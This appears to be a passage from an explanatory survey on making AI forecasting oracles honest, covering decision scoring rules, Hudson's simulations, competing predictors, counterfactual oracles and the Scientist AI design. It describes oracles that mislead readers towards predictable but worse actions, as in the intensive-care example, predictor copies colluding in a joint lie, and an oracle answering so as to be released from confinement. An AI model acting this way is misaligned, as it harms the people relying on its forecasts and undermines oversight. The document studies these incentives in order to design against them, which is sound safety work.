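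*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) formalises the situation. The reader lists the possible actions and asks for the probability of every outcome under each. She commits in advance to a decision rule, which turns the forecasts into a choice of action. She then acts, sees one outcome, and pays the forecaster according to the forecasts, the action and the outcome. Because she sees only the result of the action she took, an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest answers.

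### A lie that nobody can check

The standard example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). A reader wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. She follows the max decision rule, taking the action whose forecast she likes best. Boeken and colleagues work through the example with the Brier score, and Hudson with the logarithmic score. The table negates the Brier score so that higher is better in both columns.

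| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action she takes | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | 2 | −0.1875 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.51 | 2 | −0.255 | −0.703 |

If the oracle is honest, the reader takes action 1. The forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whatever happens, for a Brier score of −0.25. If the oracle instead reports 0.2 for action 1, she takes action 2. The forecast of 0.25 is off by 0.75 a quarter of the time and by 0.25 the rest of the time, so the expected score is −(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) = −0.1875. Misreporting therefore raises the oracle's expected score and lowers the reader's chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.25.

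The last row shows why the oracle understates the merits of action 1 instead of exaggerating those of action 2. The reader takes action 2, so any exaggeration about it would count against the oracle. She never finds out that the oracle was wrong about action 1, because she doesn't take it.

The reader can't detect the dishonesty from the oracle's track record either. Over many such decisions, the oracle forecasts a 25% chance of a good outcome for the action the reader takes, and good outcomes follow 25% of the time. An honest oracle would be equally well calibrated but score worse on average, so a customer comparing the two on accuracy would choose the dishonest one.

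In Hudson's intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. An oracle can accurately forecast the risk both with and without extra care, but it scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and a higher risk with it. The doctors then withhold the extra care, and patients die at the forecast rate of 90%. The oracle's expected Brier score is −0.09, compared with −0.16 if it had reported both risks accurately.

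This differs from an ordinary conflict of interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of an expert who misreports demand for certain products so that the company's research budget favours her own division. Othman and Sandholm's expert has no such stake. Being paid for accuracy is the only reason it comes to prefer one action, so a reader can't avoid the problem by hiring a disinterested forecaster and paying it in the usual way.

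### Two kinds of correctness

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action the reader has some chance of taking after she reads it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about every action she then has no chance of taking. The forecast itself helps determine which actions fall into each group. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast gives the outcome a probability of 0.2 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. It is observationally correct because the reader takes action 2, and the probability under that action is 0.25. It is counterfactually incorrect because the probability under action 1 would have been 0.5.

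Errors about options not chosen can persist even if nobody gains from predictability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a program that must choose between rewards of 5 and 10, and that uses a simulated betting market to estimate the value of each choice. One trader, who holds most of the money, bets that the 5 is worth 5 and the 10 is worth nothing. The program takes the 5 and the market cancels the bets on the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets in the next round. The program may go on choosing the 5 forever. Sam Eisenstat comments below the post that a rich, hostile trader is a worst-case assumption. But a false forecast that deters people from an action also keeps them from collecting evidence that the forecast is wrong, whatever the forecaster's motive.

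### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the reader follows the max decision rule, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper if a fully honest report always earns the best expected score and every report that earns it is observationally correct. This standard is lenient because it allows the oracle to make errors about rejected actions as long as they don't raise its expected score. Hudson concludes that a reader who relies on one predictor and a symmetric scoring rule can't be sure of always taking the action she would prefer if she knew the truth.

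A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the actions and outcomes doesn't change the score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. A forecaster who gave 80% to the outcome that occurred gets the same score whether the patient recovered or died. Designers like this because they need only record what happened. With an asymmetric rule, they would have to decide how much better each outcome is than the others and build those judgements into the rule. Hudson points out that specifying human values so fully is well known to be a difficult part of AI alignment, and avoiding that task is much of an oracle's appeal.

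To see why this result holds for two outcomes, let V(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast for an action with probability q of a good outcome. Symmetry gives V(q) = V(1 − q), so V(0.1) = V(0.9). Strict properness makes V strictly convex, so its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points, and V(0.5) is lower than V(0.1). If the best action has a 50% chance of success and the alternative has a 10% chance, the oracle therefore gets a higher expected score by understating the best action's chance so that the alternative is chosen. This is true for any symmetric, strictly proper rule the designer picks.

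Boeken and colleagues extend another of Othman and Sandholm's theorems. If the reader always takes the action that looks best to her, no scoring rule, symmetric or not, can make honesty about the rejected actions strictly better than dishonesty. Under a proper rule, the forecasts for those actions can affect the score only by determining which action she takes. Designers can still get honest answers about the chosen action by giving up symmetry or by scoring several predictors against one another.

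### When the forecast for the chosen action is wrong too

Under the max decision rule, the oracle doesn't need to lie about the action the reader takes, because it can make its forecasts for the other actions as low as necessary. Under other decision rules, it may have to.

Boeken and colleagues keep the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 but change the reader's decision rule. She now takes action 2 only if the forecast for action 1 is at most 40% and the forecast for action 2 is at least 40%. A hospital might follow this rule if action 1 is its standard treatment and action 2 is a cheaper one. It would switch only if the standard treatment looked poor and the cheaper one met a minimum standard. If the oracle honestly reports 50% and 25%, the hospital keeps the standard treatment and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the oracle reports 40% for both, the hospital switches. The forecast for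 the cheaper treatment is then fifteen percentage points too high, but the expected score rises to −0.21 because that treatment's outcome is easier to predict. The oracle could gain in the same way with unconditional forecasts.

Their Theorem 2 shows how general the problem is. Write S(F, P) for the expected score of reporting F when the truth is P. Suppose there are two distributions, P₀ and P₁, and a wrong forecast F of P₁, such that

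S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁).

This means that a somewhat wrong forecast of something predictable scores better than a perfect forecast of something less predictable. The hospital example meets the condition, since −0.25 < −0.21 < −0.1875, and so does the logarithmic score with the same three probabilities. By the theorem, such a scoring rule is not observationally proper, even if every target is forecast-invariant. In at least one world, no observationally correct forecast earns the best expected score. This holds whether we consider only readers whose choice is fully determined by the forecasts or only readers who always give every action some chance.

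The theorem covers every decision rule, including absurd ones. In the proof, the reader takes the predictable action only if the oracle makes one particular false claim about it. The result therefore rules out a guarantee for all readers, but a particular reader may still get honest answers. The hospital's rule is plausible, though, since committees often require an option to meet a minimum standard before considering it.

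Acting at random some of the time isn't enough to prevent this. Boeken and colleagues have the reader choose by coin flip in a third of cases and follow the hospital's rule in the rest. Every forecast then has some chance of being scored, but reporting 40% for both treatments still scores about −0.22, better than the −0.24 for honest forecasts. The designer would also have to change how the scores are calculated.

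### Which actions does the oracle favour?

Boeken and colleagues describe the oracle as manipulating its reader towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In their traffic example, jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. The forecaster announces a terrible jam on Route A, everyone takes Route B, and the forecast for Route B proves accurate, whether or not the drivers had a worse journey.

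With a yes-or-no outcome and a symmetric scoring rule, an oracle prefers the action whose probability of success is furthest from one-half, in either direction, while the reader wants the one most likely to succeed. If the better action succeeds with probability a and the worse one with probability b, the oracle gains by steering her to the worse one exactly when a + b is less than 1. For the Brier score, its gain is (a − b)(1 − a − b).

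| Chance of success, better action | Chance of success, worse action | Action the oracle prefers | Gain from steering to the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Better | None |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Neither | None |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Worse | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Worse | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | Worse | 0.19 |

The fourth row covers the intensive care unit, where success means survival. If every option will probably succeed, the oracle's incentive and the reader's goal favour the same option. If every option will probably fail, the incentive favours the one most certain to fail. The incentive is therefore most dangerous when even the best available action will probably fail. The results of actions with a long record are also usually easier to predict than those of new ones, so an oracle will often have an incentive to disparage an untried treatment or reform.

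The wording of the question also affects the oracle's incentive to steer the choice. Suppose one action is certain to turn out well, in one of ten equally likely ways that the question distinguishes, and another is certain to end in one particular disaster. An honest forecast has an expected logarithmic score of −2.30 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the reader asked only whether things would turn out well, both forecasts would score 0 and the oracle would gain nothing by steering.

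The oracle has little incentive to steer the choice when the actions are about equally predictable, because it would gain almost nothing. A large difference in value between the actions also discourages steering, though less directly, because the oracle has to distort its answers more to change the reader's mind. A larger distortion carries no penalty if she never takes the rejected action, but she is more likely to notice it, and the penalty is larger if she does take that action.

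Suppose the decision maker's superior sometimes overrules her and imposes the action that looked worse. In Othman and Sandholm's example, lowering the forecast for action 1 to just under 25% raises the oracle's expected score unless the superior overrules her at least a third of the time. If the true chances are 90% and 5%, the oracle must lower a forecast by 85 percentage points to gain 0.0425 in expected score, and the lie stops helping once the superior overrules her in about 5% of cases.

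Hudson observed this effect in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecasts it liked better. Hudson trained a model to predict the outcomes, and the training accounted for how each forecast changed the reader's choice. The model became very accurate about the actions the reader took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at about that point the reader's results stopped improving.

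The errors reinforced one another. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the reader away from that action, and training discouraged corrections that would have made her more likely to choose it. Hudson deliberately built this incentive into the training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create it. The environment also limited the harm somewhat, because the actions the reader valued most tended to have more predictable outcomes.

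## Which scoring methods make conditional answers honest?

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result covers a single predictor, a symmetric scoring rule, one observed outcome per decision, and a reader who always takes the action that looks best. Researchers have found four ways around it, each of which drops one condition. The reader can make several predictors compete, give the oracle a higher score when things turn out well, score many outcomes together, or sometimes choose an action at random.

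In the two-action example from the last section, a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and 25% under action 2. Under the ordinary Brier score, an oracle gains 0.0625 by reporting 20% for action 1, because the reader then takes action 2.

### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the reader choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. She then divides the oracle's score by the probability of the action she took:

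s(pₐ, y) / dₐ

Here, s is any strictly proper scoring rule, pₐ is the forecast for the action she took, y is the outcome, and dₐ is the probability with which she took that action.

Suppose she takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The forecast for the less attractive action counts in only one decision in a hundred, but dividing by 0.01 multiplies its score by 100. On average it weighs as much as if she always took that action and scored it in the usual way. For any number of actions, the expected score is

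Σ dₐ × S(pₐ, qₐ)/dₐ = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ),

where S(pₐ, qₐ) is the expected score of the forecast pₐ when the true probability is qₐ. The dₐ cancel, so the oracle can't raise its expected score by changing which action she is likely to take. It can only make each forecast more accurate.

In the example, honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, whichever action she favours. Reporting 20% for action 1 lowers this to −0.5275. If she randomised but didn't divide the score by the chosen action's probability, the same lie would raise the expected score from −0.249 to −0.189.

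Chen and colleagues designed the method for markets in which experts take turns revising the forecasts, and the organiser pays each expert for improving on the previous one. An expert may therefore want to steer the decision towards the option whose forecast it has improved most. In their example, the market's forecasts are a 60% chance that developer A would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and agrees about B. It can earn money for correcting A's figure only if the manager hires A, so it has a reason to push B's figure below 70%. Dividing by the probabilities removes this motive too.

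They also prove that in these markets, no scoring method can make honesty about every action strictly best unless every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will never take, any given report has the same expected score for both. The expert whose honest report has the lower expected score can do better by copying the other's report. If the two honest reports have the same expected score, either expert can copy the other's without lowering their own score.

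The method is difficult to apply because the reader must divide by the exact probability of each choice, and Hudson doubts that human decision makers usually know it. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the correctly weighted score would be enough, but that it is unclear whether one exists. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the forecasters only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

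The scores also become very noisy. If the oracle understates action 1, the reader takes that action in one decision out of a hundred, and the oracle's score is then either −64 or −4. An honest oracle would have scored −25. Understating lowers the score by 9 points on average in these rare cases and doesn't change it in the others, so a developer would need many decisions to train the oracle to stop. Hudson points out that the training data needed grows without limit as the smallest probability shrinks.

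The reader's budget also limits how small a chance she can give any action, because the payment is divided by the chance of the action she takes. If the payment before division could reach $1 for any action and her budget is $100, she must give every action at least a 1% chance. With 21 actions, she would pass over the best-looking one in 20% of her decisions. With more than 100 actions, she couldn't use the method on that budget.

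The most serious problem is that the decision maker must commit to sometimes taking actions she expects to be worse. In Chen and colleagues' example, a project manager must sometimes hire the developer she expects to be slower, which they admit is "simply not credible behavior". A minister would find it even harder to ignore an epidemic because a random number generator selected that option. She also cannot exempt actions that look catastrophic, because she relies on the oracle's forecasts to identify them. If she rules out any action with more than 10,000 predicted deaths, the oracle can safely lie about any action by predicting 10,001.

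In some settings, uncertainty about other people can replace the random choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a mechanism in which people report simultaneously, without knowing what the others will say. The reports fully determine the decision, but under certain conditions nobody can rule out any decision when they report. This uncertainty is absent when there is only one oracle and it has access to its reader's decision rule.

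### Paying for good outcomes

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a firm that always follows the advice that looks best and can't commit to choosing at random. One simple solution is to give the adviser a share in the firm. If the reader values a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0, she could give the oracle 10% of the value. With a 50% chance of a good outcome under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2, the oracle's expected share is 0.05 from action 1 and 0.025 from action 2, so it has an incentive to favour action 1.

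A fixed share doesn't reward correct probabilities, though. The oracle could report 90% and 10% and expect the same payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by selling the oracle shares at a rising price. The oracle buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the price at which it stops reveals the action's expected value.

With two outcomes, the simplest such price schedule is equivalent to a familiar scoring rule. If r is the reported probability and y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the oracle's payment is proportional to

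y − (r − y)².

This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the outcome is good. An honest oracle expects a score of q² from an action with probability q of success, or 0.25 from action 1 and 0.0625 from action 2. Understating action 1 now lowers its expected score by 0.1875. A much smaller bonus wouldn't be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, an oracle would prefer an action certain to fail over one with a 10% chance of success.

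The reader may learn something privately before she acts, which caused problems for conditional markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow for this by having the oracle recommend an action for each thing she might learn, and selling the oracle shares that pay out only if she learns that thing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with more than two outcomes, a scoring rule that never discourages the best recommendation can strictly reward only the recommendation, its expected value to the reader, and predictions of what she will privately learn. Suppose a hospital cares only whether patients recover, but would also like to know how long they will stay. If it rewarded accurate forecasts of the length of stay, then whenever two treatments were almost equally good, the oracle would favour the one with the more predictable stay.

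Boeken and colleagues get around this limit in their Theorem 4 by assuming that no two actions are almost equally good. They score the oracle by

U + Δ × S′,

where U is the value of the outcome to the reader, S′ is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. Steering the reader to a worse action costs the oracle more than Δ and can gain it at most Δ in accuracy. It therefore helps her find the best action and then has a strict incentive to describe that action's outcomes correctly.

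The reader must know this minimum difference before she asks. Boeken and colleagues suggest that she might know it for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If she is wrong about it, the damage is limited, because the oracle never gains by leading her to an action more than Δ worse than the best one. A small Δ therefore protects her choice, but it also gives the oracle very little reason to be accurate. With Δ = 0.01, a forecast that is off by ten percentage points reduces the oracle's reward by only 0.0001 under the Brier score.

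Hudson's main objection to rewarding the oracle according to the reader's utility is that someone has to specify that utility. Instead of writing down all her values in advance, the reader could grade the one outcome that happens. But then the oracle would gain from anything that raises the grade, including outcomes that change what she wants or leave her unable to report honestly. It would also have a stake in what happens in the world, which designers hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

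If the reader asks several experts, then under Oesterheld and Conitzer's result she generally can't let any of them bet against her project, because anyone who did would want it to fail. She also can't pay experts by how much they change her mind, because two findings that imply the same expected value must earn the same, even if one overturned her decision and the other changed nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each expert according to how useful their information is likely to be, judged before anyone knows what it is.

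### Scoring the error without the luck

The expected Brier loss is the squared bias plus the outcome variance, and the variance gives the oracle a reason to prefer predictable actions. Boeken and colleagues propose removing the variance from the score, so that the oracle is penalised only for the gap between its forecast and the distribution that actually results. Their Theorem 5 proves that a forecast has the smallest possible penalty, zero, if it is correct for every action the reader might take. If the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper, any forecast that is wrong about one of those actions has a larger penalty.

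The reader can't observe this gap directly, because she doesn't know the true probability, q. Nor can she set penalties on a single yes-or-no outcome that equal the gap on average. Whatever penalties she chooses for a good outcome and a bad one, the expected penalty is linear in q, whereas (p − q)² is quadratic. Two independent outcomes are enough, because the chance that both are good is q².

Suppose the reader takes the same action n times under the same forecast p, and a fraction f of the outcomes are good. Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared bias by

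(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The first term is too large on average because f varies by chance around the true probability, and the second term removes exactly this excess. With several actions, the reader calculates the estimate for each action and weights it by how often she took it.

For example, suppose the oracle correctly forecasts a 25% chance of a good outcome for action 2, and the reader takes that action twice. The penalty is 0.0625 if both outcomes are bad (56.25% of the time), −0.1875 if one is good and one is bad (37.5%), and 0.5625 if both are good (6.25%). Weighted by these probabilities, the penalties average to zero. A correct forecast of 50% for action 1 also has an average penalty of zero, so the oracle no longer gains by steering the reader to action 2.

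The oracle isn't penalised for steering her either. If it reports 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, she takes action 2, the forecast for that action is correct, and the average penalty is still zero. To penalise this lie, she must sometimes take the action that looks worse. If she does so 1% of the time, the lie adds 0.0009 to the average penalty. That is a weak incentive, but she doesn't need to know the exact probability of taking that action or divide by it.

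Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't require forecast-invariance. In the school example, where a higher published risk made people more careful, the Brier score favoured reporting about 67% when the accurate figure was 70%. Under the new penalty, 70% is the best report. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish between fixed points. In the newspaper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have a penalty of zero, so the oracle would have no reason to choose the one that is best for the bank.

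The method works only for decisions with repeated outcomes. A hospital could use the same forecast for 200 similar patients, treat them, and then score the oracle, but a minister who closes the country's schools once has only one outcome to score. Even with many outcomes, the estimate fails if they aren't independent. If a severe flu season determines whether all 200 patients do well or badly, f is always 0 or 1, the correction is zero, and the penalty reverts to the ordinary Brier loss.

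### Making predictors compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule, the single outcome and the reader who always takes the best-looking action, but has her ask at least two predictors. Each predictor's score is

its own score − the average score of the other predictors,

where both parts use the forecasts for the action she took. These net scores always add up to zero. If an action's outcome is hard to predict, all the predictors' ordinary scores suffer equally and the differences between them stay the same. When the predictors disagree about an action, the reader goes by the most favourable forecast.

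The table shows what happens in the two-action example with the Brier score. Each pair of forecasts gives action 1 first.

| Predictor A reports | Predictor B reports | Action she takes | A's expected net score | B's expected net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | 1 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | +0.1225 | −0.1225 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

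In the second row, predictor B tells the lie that worked for a single oracle. But A reports 0.5 for action 1, so the reader takes that action anyway, and B loses 0.09 for its error. In the last row both predictors lie and neither loses anything. This arrangement is unstable because either predictor could gain 0.09 by switching to an honest report of 0.5 for action 1, which would lead the reader to take that action.

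The proof generalises from these cases. In an equilibrium, no predictor can improve its expected score by changing only its own report. With two predictors, each must therefore expect a net score of zero, since either could guarantee zero by copying the other. Suppose the reader, who goes by the most favourable forecast, takes an action because some predictor exaggerated its merits. A rival can correct its own forecast for that action without changing her choice, and then it scores above zero. If the predictors instead understate the merits of the best action, a rival can report honestly about it, get it chosen, and again score above zero. So in every equilibrium, the reader takes the best action and all the predictors are right about it.

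Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule works for every set of preferences the reader might have, except that one can add terms that depend only on the other predictors' forecasts. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer would have to build them in. The proof doesn't rule out the other methods, because each changes something Hudson holds fixed. Boeken and colleagues call the competition a notable way around their impossibility theorem.

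With two predictors, a reader who does not want to discard the less favourable forecast can average the two instead, as long as her preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With more predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose ten predictors all report 0 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. If one of them changes its report, it can raise the average for action 1 to 0.1 at most, while the average for action 2 stays at 0.225 or more. No single predictor can therefore change the reader's choice, even if action 1 is better, so the error persists. The theorem in Hudson's 2024 preprint covers any number of predictors if groups of them can cooperate. In this example, nine predictors could change their reports together, which would raise their scores and lower the tenth's. The reader could also pick one predictor at random and follow its advice, which works for any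 number of predictors.

The competition also makes long lists of actions manageable. Besides a method that repeatedly halves the list, Hudson offers a shortcut for powerful predictors. The reader first asks one predictor which action she will choose, and scores that answer separately for accuracy. She then holds a single competition between that action and the option of choosing from all the rest, which ends the search if the predictor guessed correctly.

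The reader must compare probability distributions that may cover thousands of possible outcomes. She could find that harder than using Oesterheld and Conitzer's method, which requires her to grade the one outcome that occurs.

### Experiments with eight actions

Hudson tested two versions of the competition in the eight-action, eight-outcome simulation where an ordinary model learned to mislead its reader. In one, the model competes against an identical copy that training treats as fixed. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produces two slightly different forecasts, which compete with each other.

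With both forms of competition, accuracy across all eight actions kept improving, as did the reader's results, without the late drop in accuracy that Hudson saw in the ordinary model. The ordinary model was still the most accurate about the actions the reader took.

Hudson also tested whether further training could stop models that had already learned to manipulate the reader. He compared the two kinds of competition with a simpler fix that keeps the training process from taking account of the reader's choice, which resembles training on historical data. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler fix, since the two produce nearly the same updates. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely, and gave the reader better results. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster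 gains if the reader takes the disputed action.

The results barely changed when the experiments used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors, or trained the model on historical data first. But the simulated reader in the main experiments had some chance of taking any action, which makes honesty easier to enforce than with the theorem's reader, who always takes the best-looking action. One check restricted the simulated reader to actions with above-median value. The predictors also learned by small adjustments and didn't deliberately search for the highest-scoring report, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that does.

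### When predictors know different things or collude

The theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that predictor B knows nothing and reports 50% for everything. B's expected Brier loss is always 0.25, so A's score is again measured against a fixed number, and A prefers predictable actions. If the reader averages the forecasts and A is honest, she takes action 1 and A's net score is zero. If A instead reports 20% for action 1, the averages are 35% and 37.5%, she takes action 2, and A gains 0.0625, exactly what a single oracle would gain from the same lie.

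Acting on the most favourable forecast prevents this lie, but when predictors make honest mistakes, that forecast is often the one that overestimates the most. The more actions the reader considers, the more likely she is to choose one that a predictor has overrated.

Hudson regards the shared-information assumption as an important gap in the theory, though less of a concern when both predictors are parts of the same model. The slightly different forecasts in his experiments didn't lead to dishonesty. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another possibility, which is to divide the work between two experts. One recommends an action and receives a payment proportional to its value to the reader. The other can't overrule the recommendation and receives a Brier score for predicting the action's outcome. Since the second expert can't affect the choice, an ordinary accuracy score is safe, whatever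 each expert knows. But the reader must once again put a value on outcomes.

Using copies of one model makes collusion easier. Predictors that care only about their net scores neither gain nor lose as a group by lying together, because those scores always add up to zero. Each predictor could still gain by abandoning the joint lie, which makes the lie hard to sustain. But a predictor that expects its copy to do whatever it does has no such incentive, because identical reports always score zero. This doesn't matter in Hudson's training setup, where the updates treat the copy as fixed, but it could matter for a system that reasons about its copy when it answers.

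The predictors have more reason to collude if they have learned a slightly wrong goal. Suppose both care about their ordinary accuracy scores instead of the difference between them. If both report 20% for action 1, the reader takes action 2 and each predictor gains 0.0625, as a single oracle would. They would also have a reason to collude if they cared which action the reader took. The method therefore depends on the developer successfully training the predictors to compete.

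### Honesty about the actions not taken

Even when all the assumptions hold, honesty about the actions the reader rejects is only one of several equally good strategies. The predictors gain nothing by lying about those actions, and a large enough lie lets a rival gain. Suppose predictor B understates how well action 2 would turn out. Predictor A could overstate it just enough to make the reader choose that action, and would gain if B's error were larger than its own.

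With the Brier score and two outcomes, this works whenever B's error exceeds the difference between the best action's chance of success and action 2's. In the example the difference is 25 percentage points, so B could report any figure down to zero for action 2 without letting A gain. If action 2 really had a 45% chance, B could safely understate it by only five points. Forecasts therefore have to be nearly right for actions close to the best one, but can be almost worthless for poor ones. The logarithmic score is stricter at the extremes, since its penalty for calling a possible outcome impossible has no limit.

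This may not matter to a reader who only wants to choose well, but it matters a great deal if she wants to use the forecasts for something else. Hudson gives the example of a developer who trains another AI system on the predicted results of many possible actions, only one of which the system can carry out. If the forecasts for the other actions were wrong, the system would learn from those errors.

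One solution is for the reader to take an action that the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. This tests any lie that a rival doesn't repeat, and Hudson proves that complete honesty about every action is the only equilibrium. But if the predictors' estimates differ even slightly by accident, the reader will take actions only because the forecasts for them differ.

A more practical option is to randomise a little, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but only among actions the reader would be willing to take if she knew the truth. A minister might choose the best-looking policy with 95% probability and divide the remaining 5% among policies that look nearly as good. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, the predictors must then be honest about every policy that has some chance of being chosen. The minister never has to risk a catastrophic action, because if one predictor falsely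 calls a good policy catastrophic, its rival can score better by telling the truth.

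## What if the oracle has no stake in how its predictions turn out?

The scoring methods above assume that an oracle will maximise its score, and are designed to make honesty the best way to do so. Another approach is to ensure that the oracle gains nothing from what people do with its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to do it through the whole training process.

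### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. If designers paid such an oracle after people had read its answer, it would give the answer that got it released. The counterfactual oracle avoids this as follows:

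1. A user asks about some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers.
2. A random device erases the answer with a small probability, say 1%.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the true value of F, scores the answer with a strictly proper scoring rule, and rewards the oracle.

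The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time they read its answer. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given the erasure E. This value doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, so the target is forecast-invariant.

The counterfactual oracle therefore gives a forecast conditional on nobody reading it. As with most scenario projections, the condition usually isn't met, because people read 99% of the answers. The designers erase the other 1%, chosen at random, before anyone reads them. Because the choice is random, the erased questions are on average no easier or harder than the rest, and no hidden cause links erasure to the outcome. The oracle's accuracy on erased answers is therefore a fair test of its other answers as forecasts of what would have happened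 if each had gone unread.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on their 26 simulated companies, whose profits respond to published forecasts. A small neural network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would earn 20 if nobody saw a forecast gets a published forecast of 20 and then earns 26.

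For some questions, the reader needs the baseline. A driver, for example, wants a collision warning to describe what will happen if she gets no warning. But an investor who reads a public profit forecast wants to know what the company will earn now that everyone has read it, and the counterfactual oracle doesn't predict that.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The automated scoring system must be safe from manipulation. With a 1% erasure rate, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and the user loses the answer to that question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Users then never lose an answer, but they also have no real erasures they can use to check the oracle's model of what happens when nobody reads its answer.

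Users must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and that answer might be self-fulfilling. The same problem could arise if several companies ran counterfactual oracles with separate random devices, since each oracle would be scored while the public was reading the others' answers.

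### Erasing conditional answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automated system has no result to score. This suggests a way to combine erasure with conditional questions.

Suppose a minister asks what would happen under each of two actions. When the device erases the answers, she chooses an action without having seen them, and the oracle gets an ordinary Brier score for its forecast about that action. Its answers can't affect her choice, so it can't gain by steering her. In the example where a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2, suppose she tosses a coin when the answers are erased. An honest oracle's expected score in those cases is −0.219, compared with −0.264 for an oracle that understates the chance under action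 1 as 20%. The minister doesn't have to divide by any probabilities or find a second predictor.

The minister does need the coin. If officials in the school example decided in their usual way after an erasure, they would still close schools mostly in severe waves, and the oracle would learn that closures are associated with high deaths rather than that closures reduce deaths. The minister must therefore commit to occasionally making an important decision at random, which is also the main obstacle to Chen and colleagues' method.

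### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe to read. People read every answer and the oracle's score depends on what happens next, so it can still make its own forecasts come true. An oracle asked which stock will rise most could name one that investors would rush to buy on hearing the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

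The design can handle some questions that have no obvious right answer. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most promising, fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Longer answers are riskier because, even if designers split an answer between two oracles, each could supply half of a dangerous message, with neither half harmful on its own. Restricting the oracle to a short list of possible answers limits how much damage an answer can do, but the oracle still has a stake in what its readers do.

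### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues call their design Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They want to build a system with a great deal of intelligence but very little goal-directedness or means to act.

The core of the system is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers train it on a fixed dataset to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data. Each record in the dataset is either a fact, such as a measurement, or a report that someone made a claim. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is accelerating upwards is recorded as something the society said. This labelling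 is meant to keep the predictor from copying people's errors and goals.

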